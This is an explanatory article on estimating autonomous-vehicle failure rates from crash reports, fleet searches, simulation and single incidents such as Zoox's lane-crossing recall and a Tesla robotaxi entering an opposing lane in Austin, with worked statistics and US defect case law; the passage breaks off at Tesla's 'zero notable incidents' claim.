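Crash reports can also arrive late. NHTSA found that Tesla had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. It had opened an audit by 10 October 2025, according to its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). A count taken in December may therefore miss crashes from the summer or autumn. The public versions of the reports are also partly redacted, and Hill and Parkinson question how much the public can learn from them in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026).

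### Searching the fleet's recordings

A company can look for failures that nobody reported. Its cars produce too much video to send or watch in full, so engineers program them with triggers, which are conditions that make a car save a short clip and upload it. A trigger can be hard braking, a human taking over, or a car crossing a centre line near an intersection. The clip can also include data from the software, such as the lanes it detected and the path it planned.

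A looser trigger misses fewer failures but produces more false alarms. Suppose a fleet makes 10 million intersection crossings, including 100 in the wrong lane. A loose trigger that saves a clip whenever a wheel touches the centre line might catch 90 of them. If it also goes off at one in 1,000 harmless crossings, for example when a car steers round a parked van, it produces about 10,000 false alarms. At 300 clips a day, the pace at which Tesla sorts its records, reviewers would need about 34 days to find the 90 failures.

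A stricter trigger might require the whole car to be across the line. If it caught 60 failures and went off at one harmless crossing in 20,000, reviewers would have about 560 clips and could finish in two days. But they would miss 40 failures, including those in which the car stopped only partly across the line, in front of oncoming traffic.

A more serious problem can arise when a trigger depends on the software that made the error. If the network mistakes an opposing lane for the correct exit, the car's path will match the lane the network chose, so a trigger that compares the two will not go off. To catch such failures, engineers need a second source of information: a map, a reconstruction of the junction from several cars' recordings, or a sudden takeover by the driver.

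Takeovers are useful because the driver has usually seen the same road and disagreed with the software. But a takeover does not always mean the software was making an error, since drivers also take over because they are in a hurry, want a different route or dislike how close the car is to a lorry. A reviewer has to watch the clip and check the planned path to decide whether the car was about to make an error. Operators of driverless cars have no takeovers to review, so they rely more on other triggers, remote staff and reports from passengers or the public.

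Comparing two separate searches gives a rough estimate of how many failures each one misses. Suppose the strict trigger finds its 60 failures, and a review of takeovers finds 50 cases in which the car was already in the wrong lane. If 30 failures are in both sets, the trigger caught 30 of the 50 that the reviewers found independently, or 60%. Its 60 failures are then about 60% of the total, so the total is about 100.

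This method, called capture-recapture, assumes that a failure found by one search is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. That is doubtful here because a large error is more likely both to cross the line completely and to make the driver take over. If 40 failures were in both sets for that reason, the estimated total would fall to 75, and engineers would underestimate how many they had missed.

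Once engineers know of one error, they can also search for similar ones. They might write a query for every clip in which a car turned right and crossed the centre line, though this finds only clips that match the description. Or they can use a neural network to convert each clip into a list of numbers, so that similar scenes get similar lists, and then retrieve the clips closest to the known failure. This method is less rigid, but it may return clips of similar-looking junctions where the car didn't make the same mistake.

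### From one wide turn to 62 lane crossings

On 26 August 2025 a Zoox robotaxi made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped for a time in front of the oncoming lane. Zoox then searched its field data for other unnecessary lane crossings at or near intersections. By 5 December it had found 62, none of which had led to a collision, according to the recall report it filed with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025).

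Zoox named several causes: mislabelled double-parked vehicles, unexpected route changes, and poor attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. A car that mistakes a queue for double-parked vehicles might cross the line to pass it, while a car with a new route might turn late and too wide. The first wide turn alone could hardly have revealed all of these causes, so an engineer who reviewed only the August clip might have fixed one and left the others.

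In TechCrunch's *Zoox issues software recall over lane crossings* (2025), a Zoox spokesperson said that cars had made wide turns because they turned late, and that they might stop in a crosswalk to avoid blocking an intersection at a red light. The spokesperson added that human drivers commonly do the same, but that these manoeuvres didn't meet the company's standards. That may be a fair description of the milder cases, but it is less apt for a car stopped in front of an oncoming lane, which Zoox acknowledged could increase the risk of a crash.

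Zoox released the repair in stages. An update on 7 November addressed some of the errors. Between 8 and 18 December, the company developed and checked a second update to address further causes, and on 19 December it installed this update on all its cars in use on public roads. It filed the recall three days later, after the repair was complete. The recall covered software on 332 vehicles, including driverless robotaxis and test cars with drivers.

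The 62 crossings happened over a little more than 14 weeks, or about four a week across the fleet. NHTSA's recall file doesn't include mileage or the number of intersections for that period, so the count can't be turned into a failure rate. Dividing by 332 vehicles wouldn't solve this, because the file doesn't show how many drove each day or how far.

Readers also can't tell how well the November update worked, because Zoox didn't say how many of the 62 crossings happened in the four weeks from 7 November to 5 December. Those weeks make up 28 of the 101 days, so they would have included about 17 crossings if the pace had stayed even. Three crossings would have suggested a large improvement, provided the cars drove as much as before, and 17 would have suggested none.

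The number also depends on what Zoox counted. It included partial crossings, so a count of full crossings alone would probably be lower. It counted only crossings it judged unnecessary, and two reviewers might disagree about whether a car needed to cross to pass a badly parked van. Only some of the 62 crossings may have left the car in front of oncoming traffic, and Zoox didn't say how many.

Even so, the search probably found far more errors than outside reports would have. In a few months, Zoox identified 62 lane crossings in a fleet of at most 332 vehicles. NHTSA's opening count for Tesla included at most 33 reports of opposing-lane and turn-lane errors, from about 2.9 million cars. The comparison can't show which company's cars make more errors, because Zoox counted minor crossings and had no supervising driver in its robotaxis. But the gap is so wide that no one should take a small number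 of outside reports as evidence that a system rarely fails.

### Searching for failures in simulation

Fleet searches find an error only after a car has made it on a public road, but engineers can use simulation to look for it beforehand. If they generated traffic at random, finding a rare failure would take nearly as many simulated crossings as real ones. Adaptive stress testing requires fewer simulated crossings because it uses the result of each run to choose the conditions for the next. Researchers developed it in the 2010s to test a collision-avoidance system for aircraft and later applied it to cars.

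Engineers first define the failure, for example a car entering the opposing lane at an intersection. They then list the disturbances that the search may introduce at each moment, such as a hidden arrow, a sensor error or another car braking, and give each a probability. The search is meant to find the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in the failure. A very improbable sequence is less useful, because almost any software will fail if enough goes wrong at once.

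Suppose a simulated car approaches a junction in ten half-second steps. At each step, the lane arrow is independently hidden with probability 0.1. Unknown to the engineers, the car enters the opposing lane if the arrow is hidden during all four steps in which the car chooses its path. If conditions are chosen at random, this failure would occur in about one run in 10,000 (0.1⁴).

Adaptive stress testing gives each run a score:

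score = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p₁₀ − penalty

Here p₁ to p₁₀ are the probabilities of what happened at each step, and log is the natural logarithm. A likelier sequence therefore gets a higher score. The penalty is zero if the car fails. Otherwise it might be 100 plus 10 for every metre between the opposing lane and the car's closest approach to it. Four possible runs would score as follows:

| Arrow hidden | Result | Score |
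|---|---|---|
| Never | Stays 2 m away | −121.1 |
| In three of the four critical steps | Comes within 0.5 m | −112.6 |
| In all ten steps | Enters the opposing lane | −23.0 |
| In the four critical steps only | Enters the opposing lane | −9.8 |

A learning algorithm, often the same kind that trains game-playing programs, changes the disturbances to raise the score. The near miss scores higher than the uneventful run, so the algorithm tries more sequences like it. After it finds a failure, it can raise the score further by removing unnecessary disturbances. Hiding the arrow for only the four critical steps still produces a failure, and one much more probable than a failure that requires hiding the arrow for the whole approach. The shorter sequence also shows the engineers when the car depends on the arrow.

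The algorithm needs only the disturbances and the car's resulting movement, with no information about how the driving software works, so engineers can use it even on a single network that turns images into a path. But the simulator then has to produce realistic camera images, and the network may fail because of a flaw in those images.

The score in the example can also make a failure look too rare, because it treats each step as independent. A lorry that hides the arrow at one step will probably still hide it half a second later. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) deals with the same problem in a simple braking system. Because successive frames of sensor data aren't independent, the paper uses a worst-case limit instead of multiplying the chances of an error in each frame. The chance that every frame is wrong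 can't exceed the smallest chance for any single frame. For the hidden arrow that limit is 0.1, a thousand times the 0.0001 that comes from multiplying. A failure that looks rare could therefore be fairly common on a road with many lorries.

The search is also limited to the disturbances on the engineers' list. If they leave out late route changes, a cause Zoox found in its field data, the search will never find it. It may return the same failure many times with small variations, unless the score rewards finding different ones. Because the search steers towards failure, the share of runs that fail can't be used to estimate how often the software fails on the road. Estimating that rate in simulation is a separate task, and Vaicenavicius and colleagues consider it unclear whether anyone can build an accurate enough simulation and justify treating it as equivalent to the real world.

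### Estimating what nobody has seen

After a long search, engineers may have a list of known failure types and want to know how complete it is. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives a partial answer. The chance that the next failure will be of a new type is roughly

N₁ / N

where N₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and N is the total number of failures. With 80 failures and 20 types seen once, the chance is 20/80, or 25%. (These are invented failures, unrelated to NHTSA's 80 reports.)

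This works because any of the 80 failures can be set aside and compared with the other 79. If its type was seen only once, none of the others match it, so it would have counted as new. This is true of 20 of the 80 failures. If the next failure comes from the same source as the others, it should be a new type about a quarter of the time.

Suppose the full list looks like this:

| Times each type was seen | Number of types | Failures |
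|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 |

Engineers would naturally start with the most common known type, which was seen 20 times. If they removed it completely and changed nothing else, failures would fall by about a quarter. The types that nobody has seen yet together account for about another quarter of future failures under the old release.

The estimate can also be expressed as a rate if the exposure is known. If the 80 failures came from 800,000 intersection crossings, the overall failure rate is one per 10,000 crossings, and the rate for types not yet seen is about 20 per 800,000, or one per 40,000.

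Chance affects this estimate like any other. A common approximation for the 95% interval is

N₁/N ± 1.96 × √(N₁ + 2N₂ − N₁²/N) / N

where N₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. For this list, the interval runs from about 10% to 40%. The search has clearly not found everything, but 80 failures are too few to show whether new types will account for a tenth of future failures or well over a third.

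The answer also depends on how finely the engineers divide failures into types. If they treat every wrong-lane crossing as one type, few types will have been seen only once and the list will look nearly complete, but if they separate crossings by cause, layout and weather, almost every failure may be the only one of its type. They need to define the types on a practical basis, such as whether the same repair would fix the failures grouped together, and do so before looking at the result.

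Duplicate reports make the list look more complete than it is. If five of the 20 types seen once had each been reported twice, the list would appear to contain 85 failures, with only 15 types seen once. The estimate would drop from 25% to about 18% even though the software had not changed.

For this reason the estimate can't be applied to the 80 reports in PE25012, which may include several reports of one incident. The reports also come from many releases, and NHTSA selected them because they alleged particular traffic violations, so they would leave out other kinds of failure. Zoox's 62 crossings were selected in a similar way, and the company didn't say how many had each cause. Failures from adaptive stress testing are also unsuitable, because an algorithm chose the conditions. The best data would be a random sample of one release's failures on the road, with each incident counted once.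 Only the company that runs the fleet is likely to have such a sample.

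## What one observed failure shows

A company that runs a fleet can sample its own failures, but everyone else usually has to start from a single video. One of the best-known videos shows a Tesla robotaxi in Austin, Texas, in June 2025.

### The Austin ride

Tesla opened its robotaxi service on 22 June 2025 with about a dozen Model Y cars and described the service's initial scope as limited (Tesla, 2025). Most of the riders were investors, analysts and influencers whom the company had invited. One of them, the Tesla investor Rob Maurer, filmed his ride. *U.S. regulators are circling after Tesla's Robotaxi launch included unexpected behavior* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the car hesitated at an intersection, entered a lane for oncoming traffic, and crossed a double yellow line before entering a left-turn lane, and that someone honked.

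AutoGuide's *Safety Regulators Already Looking At Tesla Robotaxi Driving Standards*, citing Bloomberg, adds that the car had entered the intersection from a left-turn-only lane and that the oncoming lane was empty. So the car didn't make the turn its lane required and exited the intersection on the wrong side of the road. The error comes 7 minutes and 21 seconds into a 22-minute film, according to heise's *Too fast, in the wrong lane, etc*. A Tesla employee sat in the front passenger seat and could stop the car, so the ride was not fully driverless.

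NHTSA contacted Tesla the next day about this and other videos, some of which appeared to show robotaxis speeding. The agency was only asking for information, as it routinely does after such reports, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Contacts Tesla on Robotaxi Issues Seen in Online Videos* (2025), though some outlets called this an investigation. On 1 July the head of NHTSA's defects office wrote to Tesla with further questions, including how large the fleet was. Tesla answered in meetings about a month later and asked NHTSA to keep the answers confidential, as Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxi in Austin Last Month* (2025) reports. Neither those answers nor any explanation of the video from the car's logs is public.

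### From one failure to a rate

Suppose this was the only wrong-lane crossing in the service's first month. Under the Poisson model, the 95% interval leaves out the expected numbers of failures, m, that would make a count of one too surprising. At the lower end, the chance of seeing one failure or more is only 2.5%:

1 − e^(−m) = 0.025, which gives m = 0.025

At the upper end, the chance of seeing one failure or none is only 2.5%:

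e^(−m) (1 + m) = 0.025, which gives m = 5.57

The upper end is about 220 times the lower.

To estimate a failure rate from this incident, we need to know how many miles the cars had driven. Tesla executives said on the 23 July earnings call that the Austin cars had driven 7,000 miles (Hetzner, 2025, *Tesla sells off after Elon Musk scraps his 2025 sales growth target*). Hetzner works this out as 20 miles per car per day, for about a dozen cars over 31 days. One failure in 7,000 miles gives an interval for the failure rate from one per 1,260 miles to one per 276,000 miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have a wrong-lane crossing every five or six weeks at the highest rate in that interval, and every 23 years at the lowest.

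At five intersections per mile, the fleet made about 35,000 crossings, and the interval runs from one failure per 6,300 crossings to one per 1.4 million. Five per mile is a guess, and it may be a poor one, because Tesla had said it would avoid difficult intersections. The true rate, whatever it was, applies only to the roads Tesla chose and the software it was running that month.

A second failure would cut the ratio of the interval's upper end to its lower end from 220 to 30. The interval for m would then run from 0.24 to 7.22.

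The count of one is also uncertain, because it includes only the wrong-lane crossings that people filmed and noticed. If there were two more that nobody posted, the true count would be three, and the interval would run from one per 800 miles to one per 11,300. Nobody can rule that out from the film, but Tesla might be able to if it searched its recordings for that month.

### Choosing the window afterwards

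The 7,000 miles cover a month, but the failure happened on the first day. At an even pace the fleet would have driven about 226 miles that day. Counting only the first day, the same failure would give a rate of one per 226 miles, 31 times the monthly rate.

Both figures are arithmetically correct, but the first-day figure is unreliable because its stopping point was chosen in response to the failure. Suppose the true rate is one failure per 7,000 miles, and an observer estimates it by dividing one failure by the miles driven from launch until that failure. In 63% of cases the failure comes before 7,000 miles, so the estimate is too high. In nearly 10% of cases it comes within the first 700 miles, and the estimate is at least ten times too high.

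Stopping a test at a failure is valid if the tester decides to do so beforehand. The upper end of the interval is then 3.69 expected failures instead of 5.57, because the tester knows there were no earlier failures. The calculation is no longer valid if the tester looks at the events first and then picks the rule that gives the more striking number. A company could do the same to make its system look safer, by picking a period that ends just before its second failure.

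The 7,000-mile figure is better than most in this respect because the launch set the start of the period and Tesla's quarterly calendar set the end. But people are examining this launch because something went wrong. If ten robotaxi services had each driven 7,000 miles in their first month, with only one wrong-lane crossing among them, the rate for new services would be one per 70,000 miles, yet news reports would still focus on the service that had the crossing.

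### How a clip reaches its viewers

This kind of selection can remove nearly all of a video's value as evidence. A likelihood ratio measures the effect. It is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another.

Suppose a tester plans a 50-mile drive in advance, and the car makes a wrong-lane crossing on it. The chance of at least one such crossing is 4.9% if the system averages one per 1,000 miles, and 0.005% if it averages one per million miles. The failure is therefore about 975 times as likely under the higher rate, a figure called the likelihood ratio. If the tester had put the odds at 1,000 to 1 against the higher rate before the drive, the two rates should now look about equally likely.

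Now suppose instead that the tester saw the failure in an online clip, that the fleet had driven 10 million miles, and that a clip of any failure in those miles would have reached the tester. The fleet would have had about 10,000 failures at a rate of one per 1,000 miles, and about ten at one per million. Either way, the tester would almost certainly have seen a clip, so seeing one is no reason to prefer either rate.

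The table shows how the ratio falls as the number of miles behind the clip rises.

| Miles the failure could have come from | Chance of at least one failure, at 1 per 1,000 miles | Chance of at least one failure, at 1 per million miles | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.005% | 975 |
| 7,000 (Austin's first month) | 99.9% | 0.7% | 143 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 9.5% | 10.5 |
| 1 million | 100% | 63% | 1.6 |
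| 10 million | 100% | 99.995% | 1.0 |

The Austin film keeps much of its value as evidence because the fleet was so small that there was little driving to select from. Even if any wrong-lane crossing in the whole month would have made the news, this one favours the higher rate by 143 to 1. A clip from an owner's car would be much weaker evidence, since owners drive billions of miles a year with FSD.

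It also helps that Maurer filmed the whole ride. He would probably have posted it whatever the car did, whereas someone with a dashcam usually posts only the seconds when something went wrong. But heise notes that most of the early riders were friendly to Tesla, and some may not have posted a bad ride.

Only a fraction of failures become public, which changes the result for the 10-million-mile case. If one failure in 10,000 becomes public, 10 million miles produce as many clips as 1,000 miles would if every failure did, and the ratio rises from 1 to about 630. The same clip from the same fleet could therefore provide almost no evidence or strong evidence, depending on a fraction that nobody has measured. Viewers who feel sure what a clip proves are usually assuming a value for that fraction without realizing it.

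Counting clips can be more useful for estimating the failure rate than watching one. If people filmed and posted every failure, a rate of one per 1,000 miles would have produced 10,000 clips from those 10 million miles. Finding only about ten after a thorough search would then be strong evidence for the lower rate. This again requires a reasonable estimate of what share of failures people film and post.

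### What one failure can settle

A single confirmed failure proves that the failure is possible, which can matter if a company has argued that its design rules out that error. The Austin incident showed that the software could exit a junction into an opposing lane, in daylight traffic, on roads Tesla had picked.

A single failure can also refute a claim that the rate is close to zero, if it happens within relatively few miles of driving. Suppose a company claimed one wrong-lane crossing per 10 million miles. At that rate, the chance of seeing one in 7,000 miles would be about 1 in 1,400. It is much easier to believe that the claim is wrong than that the company was so unlucky. A single crossing in a fleet that had driven 6.7 billion miles would not refute the claim, because about 670 would be expected at the claimed rate.

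People chose the wrong-lane crossing as the error to worry about after they had seen it, and would have focused on running red lights if the car had done that instead. Suppose there are 20 kinds of serious error, each with a true rate of one per million miles. The chance of seeing at least one of the 20 in 7,000 miles is 13%, compared with 0.7% for any particular one, so one alarming video in a launch month would not be very unusual. If each error instead occurred once per 10 million miles, the chance would be only 1.4%, so the video still counts against a claim that each error is that rare.

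The log is often the most useful thing about a single failure. Zoox found 62 lane crossings because it investigated one wide turn. In the Austin case, engineers could use a log to check whether the car misread the lane arrow, received a new route at the last moment, or kept switching between two paths. Top Gear's *Tesla's robotaxis have been caught driving erratically* (2025) describes the car as unsure whether to join a filter lane or turn left. That fits the hesitation in the film, but it is a guess made without the car's internal data.

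Logs can also show that a reported failure had a different cause. In December 2026 NHTSA rejected a petition about sudden acceleration in an estimated 2.2 million Teslas, according to Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall*. The agency concluded that drivers had probably caused the incidents, for example by pressing the wrong pedal. It had rejected a similar petition in 2021 because, in every incident with recorded data, the data indicated that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal. Many of those drivers were presumably sincere. Video is better evidence than a driver's memory, but video of the road doesn't show whether the driver or FSD was steering, so in an owner's car somebody has to confirm that FSD was on.

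### Is a safeguard missing?

Safety engineers such as Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University have long argued that crash statistics alone can't establish that a driverless car is safe. In their view, a basic error matters because something should have stopped it. Software will sometimes choose a bad path, so a well-designed car should have a separate check that rejects any path into an opposing lane unless there is a good reason for it, such as a blocked road. If the car drives into the opposing lane without such a reason, the check may be missing or broken, in which case every other bad path will get through too. They therefore consider one such error worrying even if they don't know the failure rate.

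Suppose a working check stops 99% of bad paths. When the software proposes a bad path, the car has a 1% chance of following it with the check and a 100% chance without it. If the car follows one, the likelihood ratio is 100 to 1 in favour of a missing check. Someone who began with even odds should then be about 99% sure that the car has no working check.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the software proposed only one bad path. If the software proposed 1,000 that month, a working check would have stopped about 990 and let about ten through, so a failure on film was to be expected whether the check was working or missing. If it proposed five, a working check would have had about a 5% chance of letting at least one through, and the film favours a missing check by about 20 to 1. The argument was meant to work without a rate, but it needs a different one, which is how often the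 software proposes bad paths. Only Tesla could know that number, which engineers can read from the logs.

Defenders of these systems also point out that human drivers sometimes end up in the wrong lane, and nobody concludes from one such case that humans lack some basic safeguard. Software makes errors that look stupid to us and avoids others that we often make, so they argue that the fair comparison is total harm per mile. In Austin the oncoming lane was empty, and the car may have entered it only because it detected nobody there. If so, one safeguard failed and another worked. We can't tell from the film what the car would have done if a lorry had been coming.

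I would not rely heavily on that reply, because nobody can measure harm per mile for a fleet that has driven 7,000 miles. During that month, the only alternative to examining individual errors was to wait. Hetzner mentions another error, in which the employee in the car had to stop a Tesla from running a railway crossing as a train approached. Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy at Warwick University, told Top Gear that the industry should capture such scenarios, learn from them and share them, as aviation does. Tesla's request to keep its answers confidential makes that harder.

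Repeating a test can show whether a safeguard is missing or exists but failed in a rare case. The Dawn Project (2025), a group that campaigns for a ban on FSD, staged a test in Austin with a stopped school bus and a child-sized mannequin. It says the car illegally passed the bus and hit the mannequin in all eight runs. Eight failures in eight runs imply a failure rate of at least 63% under those conditions, with 95% confidence. A member of another activist group told Streetsblog USA (2025) that he hadn't believed the car would ignore both the bus and the mannequin until he saw it.

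The campaigners chose the scene, possibly because they knew the software would fail there. The test can still help show whether the car has a working check for school buses, but it is a poor guide to how often FSD hits people, because almost all driving takes place without a stopped school bus and a child stepping out.

### How many failures make a legal defect

US law on vehicle defects has also had to deal with small numbers of failures. The leading case is *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), about pickup truck wheels that broke, decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In September 1968 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader wrote to the government about one accident in which a failed wheel had injured someone. The agency that later became NHTSA opened an inquiry, and GM found 53 wheel failures in its records. By the time the case was in court, the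 government had sworn statements from 160 owners about 436 failures. A statistician estimated that the government could have documented 1,503 failures by contacting every owner known to have reported one. GM had sold about 810,000 of these wheels, so the 436 failures amount to about one wheel in 1,900.

The judges held that a vehicle or part has a defect if it is subject to a "significant number of failures" in normal operation. They set no specific minimum, but the number must be more than trivial. It doesn't have to be a large percentage of the parts made. Whether the number is significant depends on the part's failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts, and how important the part is to safe driving. The government must also show that the failures pose an unreasonable risk. If a part should last as long as the vehicle, the government doesn't have to explain why the part failed.

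GM wanted to count only failures on trucks whose owners had kept to the weight limits in the manual. The judges refused, partly because GM's lawyer had said that everybody knows people overload trucks on occasion. They held that failures from foreseeable misuse count, and that only gross, unforeseeable abuse gives the manufacturer a defence. They sent the case back so that GM could try to prove such abuse.

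That part of the ruling could matter for supervised systems. A driver who looks away for three seconds while FSD crosses a junction is ignoring Tesla's instructions, but that is hard to call unforeseeable. If the same reasoning applies, Tesla couldn't dismiss a wrong-lane crossing just because the driver should have prevented it.

A later case shows what evidence the government needs. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), about the brakes of GM's 1980 X-cars, the judge explained that a more than trivial number of failures caused by a defect creates a presumption that the whole class of vehicles has it. The manufacturer can then try to rebut that presumption. The government lost there and on appeal because it had not proved a class-wide defect. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988), the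 judges called the government's circumstantial evidence "starkly different" from the evidence in the earlier case, where the record documented many broken wheels.

As evidence, video of a car in an opposing lane seems closer to a broken wheel than to circumstantial evidence, at least if logs confirm that the software was driving. One wheel can have a crack that another lacks, but all cars on the same software release run the same network, so a junction that causes an error in one car may well cause it in others. A court might therefore accept fewer failures from the government as proof about the whole fleet. Neither GM case involved software, so this is speculation.

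In its guidance on automated driving, NHTSA (2016) said that a vulnerability in the technology is a safety defect if it poses an unreasonable risk, and that its powers extend to risks that are still emerging. Even so, one wrong-lane crossing without a crash would probably not be enough to persuade a court. It can be enough to start an inquiry, as Nader's letter was, and the inquiry may then find more failures.

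### Three videos from school zones

The petition about Tesla robotaxis in school zones (DP26010) is currently at this early stage. Its only evidence is the three videos, and NHTSA listed no crashes or injuries when it opened the file on 9 October 2026 (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2026). *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) calls it the third federal action on Tesla's driverless fleet in about five weeks.

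NHTSA has until 21 January 2027 to decide on the petition, and no decision had been reported by early December 2026. If NHTSA denies the petition, the file closes without any penalty for Tesla (La Opinión, *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares*, 2026). NHTSA may not meet the deadline. It opened its file on the sudden-acceleration petition in June 2023 and took almost three and a half years to reject it.

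It is hard to tell how much driving the three videos came from. Lambert suspects that NHTSA's estimate of about 1,000 cars includes every car Tesla has certified in Texas, even some that aren't carrying passengers. In June, volunteers who track the robotaxis had counted only a few dozen active ones. If each car drove 20 miles a day, as in the first month in Austin, 1,000 cars would drive about 600,000 miles in 30 days, and 40 cars would drive 24,000. The best measure would be the number of times the cars pass through a school zone while its lower speed limit is in force, but there is no public count.

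Three videos could still be enough to justify an investigation, because this failure may have a simpler cause than a wrong-lane crossing. A school-zone limit usually applies only at certain hours, so the software needs both the zone's location and its hours. Austin officials gave Tesla maps of the city's schools and school zones before the 2025 launch, according to Streetsblog USA. If the software has the locations but mishandles the hours, a car might speed on nearly every pass during those hours, and NHTSA staff could see this in a few mornings of driving. If the cars speed only once in several thousand passes, staff would almost certainly see nothing wrong in that time.

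## What test drives and clean records show

If NHTSA staff watched robotaxis drive past Austin's schools for a few mornings and saw no speeding, they could rule out a high rate of speeding. A short formula gives the lowest failure rate that a clean record rules out.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same probability p of failing at every intersection crossing. The chance of n crossings without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

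(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works for miles as well as crossings, because in the Poisson model e^(−m) = 0.05 also gives m ≈ 3. The full 5% goes on the upper side because a record with no failures is always consistent with a rate of zero.

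After a clean 50-mile demonstration, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/50 per mile, or one failure per 17 miles. At five intersections per mile, the car made 250 crossings, and the bound is one failure per 83 crossings. Software that failed every 100 miles on average would still complete the demonstration without a failure 61% of the time.

The rule applies only if the tester fixed the length of the drive beforehand, used one software release throughout and would have noticed a failure. It also requires that nobody chose the drive from many because it went well. The best-known clean records all fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

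### Coast to coast without an intervention

In 2016 Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Around the turn of 2026 David Moss, who sells lidar equipment, crossed the country in his Model 3 with FSD engaged throughout. Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) reports over 2,700 miles with zero interventions. Teslarati reports that the trip covered 2,732.4 miles from Los Angeles to Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, on FSD v14.2.1.25. Moss also said there were no close calls.

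By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate is one failure per 911 miles. The table shows how often software with various failure rates would complete each drive without a failure.

| Average distance between failures | Clean 50-mile drive | Clean 2,732-mile drive |
|---|---|---|
| 100 miles | 61% | almost never |
| 1,000 miles | 95% | 6.5% |
| 10,000 miles | 99.5% | 76% |
| 100,000 miles | 99.95% | 97% |

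So the drive is good evidence that the software doesn't fail every few hundred miles, but it hardly helps distinguish software that fails every 10,000 miles from software that fails every 100,000.

It provides even less evidence about wrong-lane crossings, because a route across the country is mostly highway. If Moss went through 300 intersections, mainly on the way to chargers, the bound is one failure per 100 crossings, and sixty miles of city driving would have provided as much evidence.

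A few weeks later, the investor Alex Roy and two companions completed the route Musk had promised, in a 2024 Model S running release 14.2.2.3. *A Tesla Actually Drove Itself from Los Angeles to New York* (Hurd, 2026) reports that they drove 3,081 miles, some of them through snow squalls, and that Roy filmed the whole drive with two cameras. Taken alone, the drive gives an upper bound on the failure rate of one per 1,030 miles. But Roy and a changing team of co-drivers had tried the trip with each successive version of FSD, and this was their first success.

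A clean drive is weaker evidence if many teams attempted one and we hear only about the successes. Suppose 20 teams set out with software that fails once per 911 miles on average. Each team has a 5% chance of a clean 2,732-mile drive, but the chance that at least one team completes one is 64%. To use the rule of three properly, we would need to know about every attempt with that release, including those that failed before leaving the first state.

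One earlier attempt did become public. In 2025 the YouTuber Justin Demaree and a friend set off from San Diego in a nearly new Model Y. About 60 miles into the trip, the car was going roughly 75 mph when it hit a metal ramp on the highway, and FSD neither braked nor swerved (Dnistran, 2025, *Tesla Fan Attempts Coast-To-Coast FSD Drive*). The impact sheared off a suspension bracket, and the car later refused to charge. The repair estimate exceeded $22,000, including about $17,000 for the battery, which Tesla replaced under warranty after finding that it had a fault before the crash.

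Demaree said he had recently driven 1,000 miles from Florida to Indiana without taking over. Counting that drive and the trip with the failure, he had one failure in about 1,060 miles, and the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from one per 190 miles to one per 42,000. Moss's clean drive is compatible with most of that range. At one failure per 3,000 miles, for example, about 40% of coast-to-coast drives would be clean and about one in 50 would fail within 60 miles. With enough people trying, both results would occur even if the software had never changed.

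### Why the longest streak misleads

FSD now counts the miles a car has gone without the driver intervening. Tesla says Moss's trip was part of a streak of more than 12,000 miles, and SlashGear's *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved* reports that the streak had reached 20,000 by July 2026. Particle's *Tesla Owner Says FSD Completes Coast-to-Coast Drive With Zero Interventions* reports that a community website ranks drivers by their streaks.

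Suppose 10,000 drivers all use software that fails once per 1,000 miles on average, and each drives until the first failure. While all 10,000 are still going, the group has a failure every 0.1 miles per car. When two drivers remain, the next failure takes 500 miles on average, and the last driver then goes another 1,000. Adding up all the stages gives the expected length of the longest streak:

1,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000) ≈ 9,800 miles

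Someone who knew only about the winner would apply the rule of three to 9,800 miles and get an upper bound of one failure per 3,300 miles, which is less than a third of the true rate.

We can correct the bound if we know how many drivers the streak was selected from. For the longest of 10,000 streaks, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 12.2. A 20,000-mile streak then gives a bound of one failure per 1,640 miles, compared with one per 6,700 if we had picked the driver beforehand. So Moss's streak is still evidence that FSD does better than one intervention per 1,000 miles for a driver like him, but it is much weaker evidence than its length suggests. Nobody knows how many owners were trying, so we can't calculate the exact correction.

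The streak also spans more than one software release. Teslarati credited Moss with about 10,600 miles, but he had installed v14.2.1.25 only 12 days before its report, so he could hardly have driven all of them on that release.

A driver trying to keep a streak going may also behave differently from other drivers. Roy's group left one member at a rest stop in Pennsylvania and made a 90-minute detour to collect him, because turning back sooner would have meant disengaging FSD. Most owners would have taken the wheel, so a streak depends on the driver's patience as well as the software.

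### "Zero notable incidents"

Tesla's driverless mileage avoids one of these problems because the company counts the whole fleet. On the earnings call of 22 July 2026, its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, claimed "zero notable incidents" in more than 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles (Fox Business, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). He said the only reports were of others hitting Tesla's stationary cars, and he presented the record as proof that cameras are enough.

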